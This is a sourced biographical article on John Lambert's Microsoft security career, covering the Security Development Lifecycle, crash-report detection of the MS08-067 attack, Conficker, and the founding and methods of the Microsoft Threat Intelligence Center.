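# John Lambert's career at Microsoft: from security engineer to corporate vice president for threat intelligence

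## From IBM to Microsoft's product security reviews, 1997 to 2006

John Lambert is a computer security specialist who has worked at Microsoft since 2000 and is now a corporate vice president and Security Fellow there. He spent about ten years looking for weaknesses in Microsoft's products and later founded the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center, the company's team for tracking attackers. In his early days at the company, speakers at security conferences made jokes about Microsoft. By 2022 it employed about 8,500 people in security, and Lambert had contributed to several of the changes in between. Most of what is publicly known about his role comes from Microsoft or from his own recollections, often given many years later.

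A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the software should not allow. An *exploit* is code or input that uses such a flaw. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. *Threat intelligence* is the study of who attacks computer systems, whom they target and what tools they use, so that defenders can act on the findings.

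### The last pick at IBM

Lambert grew up in Louisiana and graduated from Tulane University in New Orleans with a computer science degree in 1997. According to *How threat intelligence became key to Microsoft's computer security*, a September 2022 profile in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, he then spent three years at IBM. When his team divided up the work on its next release, Lambert chose last because he was the newcomer, and only security was left. Nobody wanted it, he recalled, because it was not a feature, only "something we had to do in the product". He fell in love with the field and continued working in it when he joined Microsoft in 2000.

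Steve Lipner, who had joined Microsoft in 1999 to run its security response team, told DevX that the Secure Windows Initiative began in early 2000 to remove vulnerabilities from all the company's products. It started with two or three people, who were supposed to read all the code in Windows and report the security bugs. Lipner later called this plan "completely naive" in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. The team switched to training other engineers.

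### The worms and the Gates memo

A run of worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer across a network, changed the scale of the work. Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs* dates the company's first warning of the Code Red worm to 13 July 2001. Within two weeks, the worm had infected more than 300,000 Windows computers. Nimda followed the same year. The worms led some customers to reconsider Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), and the research firm Gartner told its clients to "run, don't walk" away from it. Windows XP went on sale that autumn, and within weeks an outside firm reported a critical flaw in it that a worm could have used. Christopher Budd, who worked in Microsoft's response centre, wrote in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that its staff expected a tidal wave of attacks and felt they lacked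 the resources to meet it.

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent every employee an email headed "Trustworthy Computing", asking for products as dependable as electricity, water and telephone services. In the memo, as quoted by eWeek, he told teams to "choose security" when they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem. Trustworthy Computing became the name of the company-wide effort that followed and, later, of a group within Microsoft. Lambert told the podcaster Jack Rhysider in 2020 that Microsoft created that group after Code Red, Nimda, Blaster and Slammer. Slammer and Blaster struck in 2003, so they could have helped bring about the group but not the memo.

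Lambert says he was in the room when staff asked Gates to write the memo. He told Globes that they explained that security needed the entire company, not just specialist teams, and urged Gates to send a memo like the one he had written about the internet in the 1990s. Lambert gave a more modest account in recollections that Microsoft published for the memo's twentieth anniversary in January 2022, describing a meeting "where we talked about the need for a memo on security".

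Other people close to the events give the central role to Craig Mundie, then a chief technology officer at Microsoft. Michael Howard, an engineer in the Secure Windows Initiative, recalled on the same anniversary page that he heard in late 2001 that Mundie was working on "something" to turn the company towards security. That December Howard spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Gates and left him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which he had written with David LeBlanc. Gates read it over the weekend. A few days later Mundie set out four themes (security, privacy, reliability and business practices), Gates took them up, and the memo followed. Lipner also remembered Mundie and Gates working on the commitment together. The earliest and best evidence is a report from Directions on Microsoft (2002), written within a week of the memo, that Mundie's strategy group had been working to define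 Trustworthy Computing.

None of this contradicts Lambert. Gates may well have heard the request at a meeting, perhaps the one Howard describes, while Mundie supplied the content. But Howard does not mention Lambert or a request for a memo, and Budd, who was dealing with the attacks every day, was surprised when the memo arrived. The safest reading is that Lambert was one of several people pressing for something Mundie was already working on.

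### How the Security Development Lifecycle worked

The memo set a priority without specifying a method, so Lipner's team borrowed one from the developers of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, who had stopped all other work in late 2001 to look for security bugs. Glenn Pittaway of Microsoft recalled in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle* that doing the same with Windows seemed ridiculous at first, because .NET had a few hundred developers and Windows was a "9,000-person supertanker". The Windows division nevertheless stopped development for February and March 2002. Lipner remembered it as chaotic, with the trainers barely one step ahead of the developers.

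This led to the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a required set of security steps at each stage of building a product. Lipner presented it to Microsoft's leaders in 2004. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, said the company would do it without further discussion, and the SDL took effect on 1 July. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) described six phases.

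In the requirements phase, a product team asks the central security team for an adviser, known at Microsoft as the "security buddy", who stays with the project until release. The design phase includes threat modelling, in which the team lists what each component has to protect, how someone could reach it, what harm could follow and how likely that harm is, and then chooses countermeasures. The designers also try to shrink the "attack surface", the part of the program open to an attacker, by switching off features that most users do not need. Lipner and Howard reported that the security team considered threat modelling the most important part of the SDL, although bug counts understate its value because a good model prevents some bugs from being introduced.

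During implementation, developers follow coding rules and run tools that scan the source code for known kinds of mistake, such as the buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Testers feed the program malformed input to see whether it fails, a technique called fuzzing, and trained developers read the code for errors that the tools miss. In the verification phase, when outside users are already trying a test version, the team holds a "security push", a further round of review that also covers code from earlier versions. This timing was originally an accident, because Windows Server 2003 had already reached the verification phase when Microsoft held the first push. The company kept the push there so that reviewers would see the finished code.

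The Final Security Review is part of the release phase. In the support phase that follows, engineers fix the vulnerabilities that outsiders report and ask why the earlier steps missed each one. By March 2005 Microsoft was making the whole process mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network. Stand-alone games for young children were exempt.

Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to claim that the SDL worked, but they had some encouraging figures. In the two years after the release of Windows Server 2003, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for its web server, which Gartner had earlier told people to move away from. That bulletin concerned a component that is off by default. Bulletins are a rough measure of security, since one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities and they include only flaws that somebody has found.

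### Final Security Reviews and who could stop a release

The central security team carried out the Final Security Review two to six months before a product was complete. It began with a questionnaire for the product team and an interview. The reviewers then rechecked bugs that the product team had first marked as security problems and later reclassified as harmless. They also checked whether the product could withstand attacks recently reported against similar software. For a major release, they ordered penetration testing, in which skilled people attack the product as an intruder would. If the testers found many holes, Lipner and Howard wanted the product team to return to the step that had failed, because patching the holes alone would leave the cause in place.

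In 2019, Lambert described a 2004 review of a product that checked a file and then trusted it, although a user with low rights could alter the file in between. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It is easy to miss because the check and the later code each look correct when read alone, but together they wrongly assume that the file stays the same. If the product runs with more rights than the user, the user may be able to gain those rights, so the flaw can be a serious vulnerability. The usual remedy is to deny the user write access to the file or to make sure that the product uses the same copy it checked.

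Andrew Cushman, a Microsoft security director, wrote in his slides for *Microsoft Security Fundamentals* (Cushman, 2006) that "Products must pass Final Security Review to ship". A year earlier, Lipner and Howard had described the review less strictly. They wrote that it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and that it gave top management an overall picture of a product's security, which leaves the decision to ship with management.

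Lambert's experience suggests that in the early days the rule needed an executive behind it. He told Globes that the first time he ran a final review, the product failed and its managers decided to release it that Friday anyway. Lambert escalated the matter to Gates, who told them to hold the product back. After that, he said, the managers "fell into line". Lambert gave neither the product's name nor the year, and nothing in the Globes account links it to the file-checking flaw of 2004. He is the only source for the story, but it fits what Lipner and Howard wrote about the security pushes of 2002, which they thought would have been much harder without active support from the top.

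In 2022, Lambert listed the creation of the SDL, and "driving it across every product", among the things that shaped his career. The published credits point to other people as its designers. TechSpective calls Lipner the "Father of the SDL". Lipner and Howard wrote the 2005 paper and thanked four members of the Secure Windows Initiative for helping to define the process: Matt Thomlinson, Matt Lyons, Jamil Villani and Eric Bidstrup. Microsoft's 2014 website on the history of the SDL presented Thomlinson, Lipner, Pittaway, Howard and LeBlanc among the key players. Lambert appears in neither list, but a list of acknowledgements is weak evidence about who did the daily work. Lambert himself describes his job mostly as applying the process, by finding and removing vulnerabilities across the whole product range and teaching product teams the techniques that outside researchers used.

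### Windows Vista at Black Hat, August 2006

By 2006 Lambert was senior enough to explain this work in public. Windows Vista, the successor to XP, was the first desktop version of Windows to go through the SDL. Microsoft presented it at Black Hat, a Las Vegas security conference whose audience included people whose job was breaking into Windows. Naraine (2006) reported in *Microsoft Has a Big Date Set with Black Hat Hackers* that no software company had presented a full day of talks there on an unreleased product before. Microsoft (2006) said it wanted feedback while it could still change the product.

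Some Black Hat regulars suspected that Microsoft's talk would be an advertisement. In *Vista, Rootkits Headline Hacker Confab* (Naraine, 2006), Marc Maiffret of eEye Digital Security predicted that nobody would learn much from it. According to *Day one at Black Hat* (2006), Jeff Moss, who ran the event, opened by denying that Microsoft, a platinum sponsor, had bought its place on the programme.

Lambert spoke on the morning of 3 August. Reporters gave him different job titles. Hines (2006), in *Microsoft Sways Black Hatters with Vista Security Pledge*, called him group manager of the Security Engineering and Communications Group, while Naraine (2006), in *Microsoft Takes LSD to Test Vista Security*, called him a senior group manager in the Secure Windows Initiative. The two titles are probably compatible, since Lipner and Howard also gave Security Engineering and Communications as their department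 when they wrote about the Initiative's work.

Lambert told the audience that Vista would be "the most secure operating system that Microsoft has ever shipped" and that it had undergone the largest commercial penetration test ever. Microsoft had given about 20 well-known outside researchers the full source code, specifications and threat models, and let them look anywhere. Each spent between a week and two months attacking the system. Microsoft had also hired members of Last Stage of Delirium, the Polish group that discovered the flaw behind the Blaster worm and had once been reluctant to share its findings with Microsoft because it distrusted the company. Lambert showed a sample of the results, including contradictory assumptions about security and what he called "failure of imagination".

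Two of Lambert's colleagues gave a talk with the same title in Malaysia the next month. Hack In The Box's *Security Engineering in Windows Vista* (2006), which outlines the talk, reports that Microsoft had banned 120 error-prone programming functions, removed more than 250,000 uses of them from existing code and produced 1,456 threat models. Lambert told Rhysider years later that many uses of such functions were not dangerous, but engineers replaced them all because that was easier than working out which ones were. The outline also mentions using crash reports to find security defects, the work that would occupy Lambert from 2007.

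Later on the day of Lambert's talk, the researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed a full ballroom how to bypass a new Vista protection that blocked low-level driver software without a valid digital signature. Her method required administrator rights, a limit that Austin Wilson of Microsoft emphasized afterwards in *back from black hat* (Wilson, 2006). He also rejected the idea that the bypass made the rest of Vista's security work pointless, a claim Rutkowska had not made. She said in *Vista hacked at Black Hat* (Evers, 2006) that Vista was "just not as secure as advertised", and she told Dr. Dobb's that she thought Microsoft had done a good job.

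The attendees Hines interviewed had much the same view. Richard Bjerregaard, who managed Windows systems for IBM customers in Denmark, was encouraged but thought Microsoft should have made some of the changes long before. Gergely Erdelyi of the antivirus company F-Secure liked how the developers had separated processes and reduced the code, but saw about as much to worry about as to like. Dave Opitz, a security analyst at Loyola College in Baltimore, called the progress impressive but "maybe not secure enough". He also found it hard to tell how much of Lambert's presentation was just clever marketing, and nobody in the audience could check yet because Vista was still months from release.

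## Finding unknown attacks in Windows crash reports, 2007 to 2014

When a program crashes on Windows, the user can choose to send a report to Microsoft through a system called Windows Error Reporting. Microsoft built the system to find bugs, and from 2007 Lambert used it to look for attacks that nobody had reported.

### What a crash report contains

The system grew out of two tools from the late 1990s. The Windows team's tool worked out the cause of a crash from a copy of the computer's memory, and the Office team's tool automatically collected a small copy and sent it to Microsoft. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009), a paper by the system's engineers, reported that the system had been running since 1999 and that about a billion computers had its software.

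Over 90% of reports contain little more than a label, made up mainly of the name and version of the program, the name and version of the component that failed, and the position of the instruction where the program crashed. Microsoft's servers use the label to sort the report into a "bucket", which ideally holds every report of one bug and nothing else. If more data is needed, the servers request a "minidump", a partial copy of memory. It includes the values the processor was working with, the stack (memory that records which function called which), a list of the loaded components and 256 bytes of code around the point of failure. By default, the target was only three memory copies per bucket every 30 days.

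Lambert told Rhysider that over a billion reports were coming in a month. That is plausible, since Glerum and colleagues wrote that the service could handle well over 100 million a day. Programmers handled this volume by sorting the buckets by size and starting with the largest. In tests of Office 2010, a quarter of each program's reports fell into less than 0.25% of its buckets, while the last quarter was spread over about 90% of them.

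This worked well for ordinary bugs, and Vista's programmers fixed 5,000 of them this way before release. It is a poor way to catch a careful attacker, who targets few machines and so leaves reports at the bottom of the list. Glerum and colleagues treated a bucket with a single report as a sorting error, because in their experience real bugs always turned up more than once.

### The DNS attack of 2007

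MS07-029, Microsoft's 29th security bulletin of 2007, fixed a flaw in the Windows DNS server, which translates the names of computers and websites into network addresses. Microsoft learned of the flaw from a customer who had been attacked and had found the attacker's tool. The company's Security Response Center tested the tool and found that it worked on a fully updated machine.

Lambert and some engineers were looking at crash reports for the same product, Windows DNS. It hardly ever crashed, and the few reports coming in all turned out to be from failed attacks that had brought the program down. If anyone had picked those reports out, Microsoft could have known about the attack much earlier than the customer's call. Lambert called this "the moment of insight" for everything that came after.

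Exploits fail because they depend on exact details of the program they attack. Lambert's examples include an exploit written for English Windows but run on the slightly different Chinese version, and one built for 32-bit Office but run on the 64-bit edition. Attackers can test an exploit beforehand, but they cannot know every victim's setup. Lambert studied the ways exploits failed so that he could recognise them, and joked in *The Inside Story Behind MS08-067* (Lambert, 2015) that he had joined "the world's smallest profession", that of "exploit failure engineer".

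Others at Microsoft were probably using crash reports for security work before Lambert, although Globes credits him with being the first there to see their security value, in 2007. Glerum and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a Microsoft team had been searching the reports for attacks on unknown vulnerabilities for five years, or since about 2004. Lambert says that a colleague, Andrew, had been reading crash reports for security "for a long time" by 2008. The DNS case seems to have given Lambert the more specific idea of searching all incoming crashes for signs of a failed exploit.

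### From a billion reports to a few

The buckets let Lambert first set aside crashes that Microsoft already understood. He then concentrated on programs that attackers were likely to choose, such as Word and Internet Explorer, because an attacker can send a victim a malicious document or lure them to a malicious web page.

Lambert also used the timing of crashes to narrow the search. A malicious document normally attacks as soon as the user opens it. An exploit that ran only when someone opened the spelling options after an hour in Word would rarely succeed, so he looked at crashes in the code that opens files and searched those for the known patterns of failure. By his account, this reduced a billion reports a month to millions that seemed interesting, then to hundreds of thousands with further clues, and then to fewer still.

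Lambert, Thomlinson and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Exploitation of Vulnerabilities Using Error Reports*, describe how software can do the last part. The document is a patent application whose original version dates from 24 June 2008, three months before the method's best-known success. The software first checks the memory copy for exploits that are already known. If it finds none, it searches for signs of tampering:

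- program instructions in an area of memory meant for data, where a coherent run of them almost never occurs by chance;
- a long row of instructions that do nothing, which attackers use as padding;
- a loop that unscrambles disguised code;
- an address that should lead to one of the program's own components but leads into a data area;
- a security defence that something has switched off.

Suspicious code matters more if it was running at the moment of the crash than if it was idle in memory when, for example, a video card failed. Finally, the software compares reports by region, Windows version and settings. If it finds a pattern, it has computers send fuller reports about the service under attack.

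Lambert was looking for evidence that somebody had already tried to exploit a bug. Other crash tools at Microsoft had different purposes, such as !exploitable, which rated how easily an attacker could use a bug. Microsoft (2009) explained that !exploitable assumed the attacker controlled the data involved. That assumption is reasonable when testers have caused the crash themselves with malformed input, but much less so for a crash on a stranger's computer.

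His method could also miss attacks, because an exploit that always works causes no crash and a user can decline to send the report. Glerum and colleagues estimated that users of Windows XP, still the most common version in 2008, submitted only 40 to 50% of their error reports.

### The report of 25 September 2008

On 25 September 2008 Lambert opened a crash report from Service Host, a process that runs Windows services in the background. Microsoft had already seen many millions of Service Host crash reports. It had fixed a flaw two years earlier, in bulletin MS06-040, and worms were still attacking unpatched machines. *The Hidden Treasure of Crash Reports?* (Wardle, 2024) quotes Lambert's description of the report's bucket, which ranked about 45,000th and had "exactly 2 hits ever". Lambert mentioned only one report to Rhysider, so he may not have counted the other.

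The report contained exploit code on the stack, so the attack was under way when the program crashed. The exploit arrived in two parts, a technique Lambert had never seen in attacks on MS06-040. It could still have been a new variant of the old attack, and he thought a second flaw of this kind in the same area of Windows was unlikely.

The old flaw, which MS06-040 fixed, was in a file called netapi32.dll. The report's list of loaded components included the file's version number, which showed that this machine already had the corrected file, so the attacker had to be exploiting something else.

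This was enough to convince Lambert, but Microsoft could not repair a flaw without knowing which code was wrong. He "pored over the code" and could not find it, so he asked Andrew for an engineer from the Security Response Center. Andrew did not want to pull anyone off a confirmed vulnerability to look for one that might not exist. He took the report himself, mainly, Lambert thought, to show that it was a false alarm. After a couple of days Andrew came to Lambert's office with a "goofy, happy smile", as Lambert remembers it. Andrew had found a flaw that gave an attacker full control of a computer over the network, without a password or any action by the user. That made it "wormable", meaning that a worm could use it.

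Press accounts tend to credit Lambert with Andrew's discovery. Globes refers to the weakness "revealed by Lambert", and Rhysider says in his narration that Lambert discovered the vulnerability. Lambert says he found the evidence of an attack and Andrew found the flaw.

### The decision to release early

Lambert and Andrew went straight down the hall to the crisis manager, Phillip Misner. In LevelBlue's *10 Years On*, Dustin Childs, who managed the case, recalls more than 15 people in the room at the first meeting and others on the phone. When Misner explained the flaw, they fell silent for a moment because everyone realised a worm was coming.

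While the Windows engineers worked on the fix, Lambert tracked the attack through new crash reports from Malaysia, Japan and Singapore. Every exploit contacted the same server in Japan. The attack was spreading more slowly than a worm would, so he thought a group was using a tool against chosen targets. But he saw only the failed attempts, and he did not know whether the exploit crashed once in a hundred attempts or once in a thousand.

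Microsoft normally released security patches on the second Tuesday of each month (Globes wrongly reports every two weeks), and companies planned their maintenance around that day. Releasing a patch early would protect people sooner, but it would also show other attackers where the flaw was, because a specialist can compare the old and new files to see what changed. Those attackers might then exploit the flaw before IT departments were ready to install the patch.

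Lambert summarised the outcome as "We had a solution and we went out of band", meaning that Microsoft released the patch outside its monthly schedule. *MS08-067*, a set of slides about the incident by Mador, Childs and Misner, dates the start of the emergency response to Monday 6 October. On 10 October the team planned to include the patch in the November updates. On 15 October the number of attacks visible in the crash reports jumped from one or two a day to twelve. Misner admitted that twelve was not a big number, but he argued that only "the good intentions of the attacker" were preventing an internet-wide worm. Microsoft raised its threat level to red on 17 October, finished the essential tests on the 21st and released the patch, MS08-067, on Thursday 23 October.

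Childs recalled that the engineers wrote the fix very quickly and spent the rest of the time making sure that it worked and broke nothing else. Misner counted 17 days "from knowledge to release", which puts the start at 6 October. The release came 28 days after the crash report of 25 September, and Lambert and Andrew needed the first 11 of those days to establish that there was a new flaw.

Logs that Microsoft later obtained from the attacker's servers supported the decision. Mador and colleagues plotted the logs beside the crash reports, and the logs peak at 159, compared with 12 for the crash reports. The graph does not define its units. If both sets count attacks, the crash reports had captured about 55 of more than 700 attacks, or roughly one in thirteen. That is not far from the one in twenty implied by the 95% reliability that Lambert later gave for the exploit. Mador and colleagues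 also date the first attacks to 17 August, more than five weeks before Lambert opened the report.

One slide gives "customer reports" as the reason for starting the emergency response, and another calls the flaw "privately reported", which seems to conflict with Lambert's account. But two of the presenters gave the same account as Lambert. Ziv Mador, who represented Microsoft's antimalware team, told LevelBlue that "it all started" when Trustworthy Computing staff led by Lambert came to his team with the news. Misner recalled that only Microsoft had observed the attacks before the release. "Customer reports" may be standard wording, or it may refer to the crash reports, which came from customers' computers. Neither the slides nor the recollections mention a particular customer who complained.

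### Conficker and the machines without the patch

The original attacker disappeared on the day of the patch's release. For some hours, perhaps a day, Lambert saw no crashes from the flaw. He then saw crash reports from security companies that were reproducing the flaw to understand the patch, and within days he saw the first new attackers. Budd (2008) wrote in *Update on MS08-067 and Microsoft Security Advisory 958963* on 31 October that the threat had not changed significantly since earlier that week. Werner (2008) described in *MS08-067 exploitation in the wild* an attack that one of his decoy systems caught on 4 November.

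Customers installed the patch unusually fast. Lambert remembered it reaching about 400 million machines in the first week. Mador and colleagues give 409 million, compared with 127 million during the Zotob worm outbreak in 2005. The installation rate was about 70% in North America and Japan but only 35% in Greater China, where WGA, Microsoft's check for pirated copies of Windows, had been poorly received a few days before.

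That still left hundreds of millions of computers open to attack. The first version of the Conficker worm appeared on 21 November. It spread only through the MS08-067 flaw and, according to Childs, did very little damage. The second, from 29 December, could also guess weak passwords on shared folders and spread on USB drives, and this version got out of control. Rhysider puts the total at ten million infected computers in more than 190 countries. Globes lists the German army, the Royal Navy and a hospital in Sheffield among the victims.

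Lambert found this disappointing and "a strong lesson". Microsoft had considered its part done once it released the patch, but much of the world remained exposed. He felt he was reliving it in 2017, when the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. Conficker is a slightly awkward example, though, because its second version could also reach patched machines, as Lambert acknowledged.

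The case also tested the Security Development Lifecycle, which had failed to catch the flaw. Michael Howard responded that the process "will never catch all security bugs" and also aims to "reduce the severity of what's missed" (CGISecurity, 2008). The evidence gives Howard some support. The faulty code was in every version of Windows, as Lambert says, but Mador and colleagues list Vista and Windows Server 2008 as unaffected by the exploits. An attacker could use the flaw without logging in only on Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003. These differences supported Lambert's praise of Vista at Black Hat better than his slides had.

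### Patents and other traces, 2009 to 2014

Few public records cover Lambert's work over the next five years, up to the founding of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center in 2014. He probably continued to lead the crash-report work in Trustworthy Computing for much of that time, but the main dated evidence is a few patents.

The patent on finding exploits in error reports names John J. Lambert of Redmond as first inventor, with Matthew Thomlinson, who helped define the SDL, and five colleagues in Cheltenham, England. None of the published accounts of Lambert's career mentions the patent, but he is almost certainly the inventor because the name, employer, town, subject and date all match. The patent office granted it in June 2014, six years after the application, according to Trea's *John Lambert*, an online list that mixes his patents with those of John Robert Lambert, who worked on software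 testing at Microsoft.

A second patent, which Trea lists under John Joseph Lambert, applies the idea to a single organisation. Microsoft's application became public in December 2010. According to RPX's *Identifying Security Properties of Systems from Application Crash Traffic*, the method picks out error reports in a log of the organisation's web traffic and checks them for signs of missing updates, unauthorised programs, malware and attempted intrusions. A security team could thus check its computers without installing anything on them.

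This was possible because computers sent the first part of each report, the label, without encryption. Glerum and colleagues had defended that choice on the grounds that it used few resources and was harmless, since the label contained no customer data. But anyone who could watch the traffic could read the label. Documents leaked in December 2013 had shown that the US National Security Agency was using such reports to learn how to break into computers. Virus Bulletin's *Windows Error Reporting used to discover new attacks* (2014) pointed this out and argued that there was no good reason to send the reports unencrypted.

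A slide that Lambert later used to outline his career also lists Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and Flame, a spying program found in 2012. Stuxnet used the MS08-067 flaw to spread (*How do Worms travel?*, 2012), and Wardle writes in *The Hidden Treasures of Crash Reports* (2024) that it was discovered because it was crashing computers. Neither source mentions Lambert, and his work on either case is not publicly documented.

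## Founding and running the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center, 2014 to 2022

After years of studying attacks on Microsoft's products, Lambert began studying the attackers. Microsoft chose him to found the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center, or MSTIC (pronounced "mystic"), and he ran it until June 2022.

### Why Microsoft wanted the team

Many of Microsoft's customers were moving from servers in their own buildings to the cloud, where they rented computers in Microsoft's data centres over the internet. "When the customers moved to the cloud, they brought with them their enemies", Lambert told Globes. Intrusions into customers' own servers had been largely the customers' problem, but intruders in the cloud were on Microsoft's machines, and Microsoft held many of the records that could reveal them.

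Hackers working for governments were a particular worry. Lambert said in Microsoft's documentary series *Decoding NOBELIUM* (2021) that they have "a durable interest in their victims". Unlike a thief, who can try another company after failing at one, a spy who wants a certain ministry's email will keep trying to get it. Blocking one attack is therefore not enough, and it helps to know which group is responsible and how it usually works.

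The founding date is slightly uncertain, but the best answer is 2014, which Globes gives and which is the only year that any of the sources here states outright. Lambert wrote in *Changing the physics of cyber defense* in December 2025 that he had founded the team "ten years ago". Jeremy Dallman, a long-serving member of MSTIC, said in a 2025 Microsoft podcast that Lambert had recruited him about ten years earlier to "do something serious about threat intelligence". Both are round numbers and fit either 2014 or 2015. A post of 26 April 2015 on Lambert's blog *Defender Mindset* has the byline "John Lambert (MSTIC)", although Microsoft could have added the team's name later.

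### How the team tracked attackers

The reporter O'Neill visited MSTIC in 2019 and, in *Inside the Microsoft team tracking the world's most dangerous hackers*, described dozens of engineers and analysts divided by adversary. One group watched Russian hackers, another North Korean hackers, and a third Iranian hackers. MSTIC was then following more than 70 government-sponsored groups under code names, and many more without names. Microsoft later said it tracked over 1,500 groups, but that figure covered all its threat intelligence teams and was not limited to groups working for governments, so it gives little indication of how much MSTIC had grown.

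Lambert told Globes that the analysts want to know which sectors and kinds of organisation a group attacks, what malware and tactics it uses, and whether it means to steal, spy or destroy. In Microsoft's *Tracking Nation State Actors* (2021), Dallman described an Iranian group that began friendly correspondence with people who worked on international policy, then sent them fake invitations to the Munich Security Conference to steal their passwords. Analysts who know this tactic can look for more fake invitations and have some idea who will receive them.

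Microsoft used the findings in its security products and in warnings to customers. In the two years to late 2021, it sent more than 13,000 warnings about government-backed attackers. Customers received these warnings when hackers targeted them, whether or not the attack succeeded.

Dallman recalled that the team said little in public in its early years. Lambert said more, and his most quoted line dates from this time.

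### Lists and graphs

Lambert's April 2015 essay, *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, grew out of a tweet. In it he argued that computers on a network depend on one another, and that an intruder who cannot break into an important machine directly can often reach it through an unimportant one. He was objecting to the way most organisations protect their computers, which is to list them, rank them by importance and put the most effort into those at the top.

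An attack graph is a map of these dependencies. Its nodes are machines and accounts, and an arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can take over the second. An arrow runs from an account to every machine on which it has administrator rights. Arrows also run from a machine to the accounts of people who log in to it, because after certain kinds of login Windows keeps the user's password, or something that works in its place, in memory. An intruder who controls the machine can copy this credential with a tool such as Mimikatz.

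In the essay, Bob manages a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a Windows network, from his own workstation. Suppose that a colleague, Alice, has administrator rights on Bob's workstation too, and that she does her daily work on a laptop. The graph then contains this path:

Alice's laptop → Alice's account → Bob's workstation → Bob's account → domain controller

An attacker could follow it in five steps:

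1. Trick Alice into opening a malicious attachment, and so gain control of her laptop.
2. Copy her login details from the laptop's memory.
3. Use them to take over Bob's workstation.
4. Wait there until Bob logs in, and copy his details.
5. Log in to the domain controller as Bob.

The attack works even if the domain controller has every update installed and no known flaw. An inventory would list that server at the top and Alice's laptop near the bottom, without showing the connection between them. Lambert concluded that every machine and account on such a path needs the same protection as the server at the end of it. The alternative is to cut the path, for example by removing Alice's administrator rights on Bob's workstation so that her laptop no longer leads to the domain controller.

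Real networks have many paths. In Lambert's larger example, an intruder on a server shared by hundreds of people can reach the most valuable machine by two routes, each through a different pair of users and a different workstation, so cutting one route leaves the other open. Some links are hard to see, such as those between two machines with the same local administrator password, or between two otherwise separate networks where one person uses the same password on both. Lambert advised defenders to draw the graph, then prune it by having fewer administrators, granting rights only for as long as someone needs them, and requiring a second proof of identity at login. He thought defenders could have the advantage because they can know their whole network, while an intruder has to discover it piece by piece.

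Attack graphs predate Lambert's essay, which ends with a list of seven earlier works, including a 2003 Black Hat talk by Gerardo Richarte and several academic papers on generating the graphs automatically. Lambert's contribution was to put the idea into two short sentences that people remembered.

Rapid7's *The Dangers Of Linear Thinking* (2016) praised the slogan but noted that it leaves a good deal out. Defenders need an accurate list to build a graph, since a machine missing from the inventory will probably be missing from the graph too. Lambert himself later recommended an accurate, real-time inventory, because "You can't protect what you don't know exists". Attackers also use lists. In October 2021 MSTIC reported that hackers linked to Iran had targeted about 250 Office 365 customers by trying common passwords on large numbers of accounts, which takes little more than a list of accounts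 and a list of passwords. Against Conficker, a list of unpatched computers would have been more useful than a graph. Defenders also need logs to find out whether an intruder is already in the network, because a graph shows only where one could go.

### The case for open sharing

Lambert also wanted defenders to work together. Many companies kept quiet about attacks because they thought sharing what they knew would help their competitors. In Microsoft's *Cultivating defense against cyberthreats* (2020), he argued that organisations facing the same attackers should pool information to anticipate the next attack. At first this meant private exchanges between people who trusted each other. "You're not trading with a vendor, you're sharing with a person", he said in a talk covered by TechCentral.ie's *Successful network defence requires a change in thinking*.

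By 2019 Lambert wanted defenders to share their knowledge more publicly, the way programmers publish code on the Microsoft-owned site GitHub for others to use and improve. He called this the "Githubification" of information security in t2's *John Lambert keynote* (2019), a recorded talk from a Finnish security conference. The tools for sharing knowledge this way already existed.

One was ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour run by MITRE, an American non-profit. It started as a spreadsheet. Adam Pennington, who leads the project, explained in MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense* that the people playing attackers and defenders in MITRE's exercises had no common way to describe what happened. MITRE released the catalogue in 2015, but it got little response at first.

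Sigma is a common format for detection rules. An analyst who has worked out which log entries indicate a stolen password can write the rule once, and other organisations can convert it for their own logging systems. Jupyter notebooks combine written explanation with runnable code, so a less experienced analyst can repeat an expert's investigation on new data. With ATT&CK, Sigma and Jupyter, a defender could look up a technique by its ATT&CK name, download a rule that detects it and follow the steps of someone who has already investigated it. In a talk in May 2021, announced in SecurityWeek's *Virtual Event Keynote*, Lambert added CodeQL, a tool for searching source code for given patterns, to these three.

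Attackers can read all this as well. Dallman said that when a sophisticated attack becomes public, criminals and other hackers analyze it as defenders do, and new variants follow. The target of a published rule can also learn from it what to change, much as other attackers had learned of the flaw from the MS08-067 patch.

Lambert does not seem to have answered this objection directly. His closest reply is his argument, in a talk covered by TechCentral.ie, that defenders should make attacks more expensive. Publicity can slow attackers by getting their servers shut down and forcing them to rebuild their tools. This argument is fairly strong when defenders publish rules about behaviour, because changing a whole way of working is hard. It is weak when they publish lists of internet addresses, which soon become useless because an attacker can replace an address in minutes. Sherrod DeGrippo, a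 colleague of Dallman's, explained this difference in Microsoft's podcast using the "Pyramid of Pain", the researcher David Bianco's ranking of how much it hurts attackers to lose each kind of thing. Addresses are at the bottom and techniques at the top.

### The hunt for NOBELIUM, 2020

NOBELIUM was Microsoft's name for a Russian state-sponsored group that broke into SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and hid malicious code in its updates, which gave the group access to the systems of customers who installed them. The main account of MSTIC's part in the investigation is Microsoft's *The hunt for NOBELIUM, the most sophisticated nation-state attack in history*. It appeared on 10 November 2021 under Lambert's byline but quotes him in the third person, so he may not have written it.

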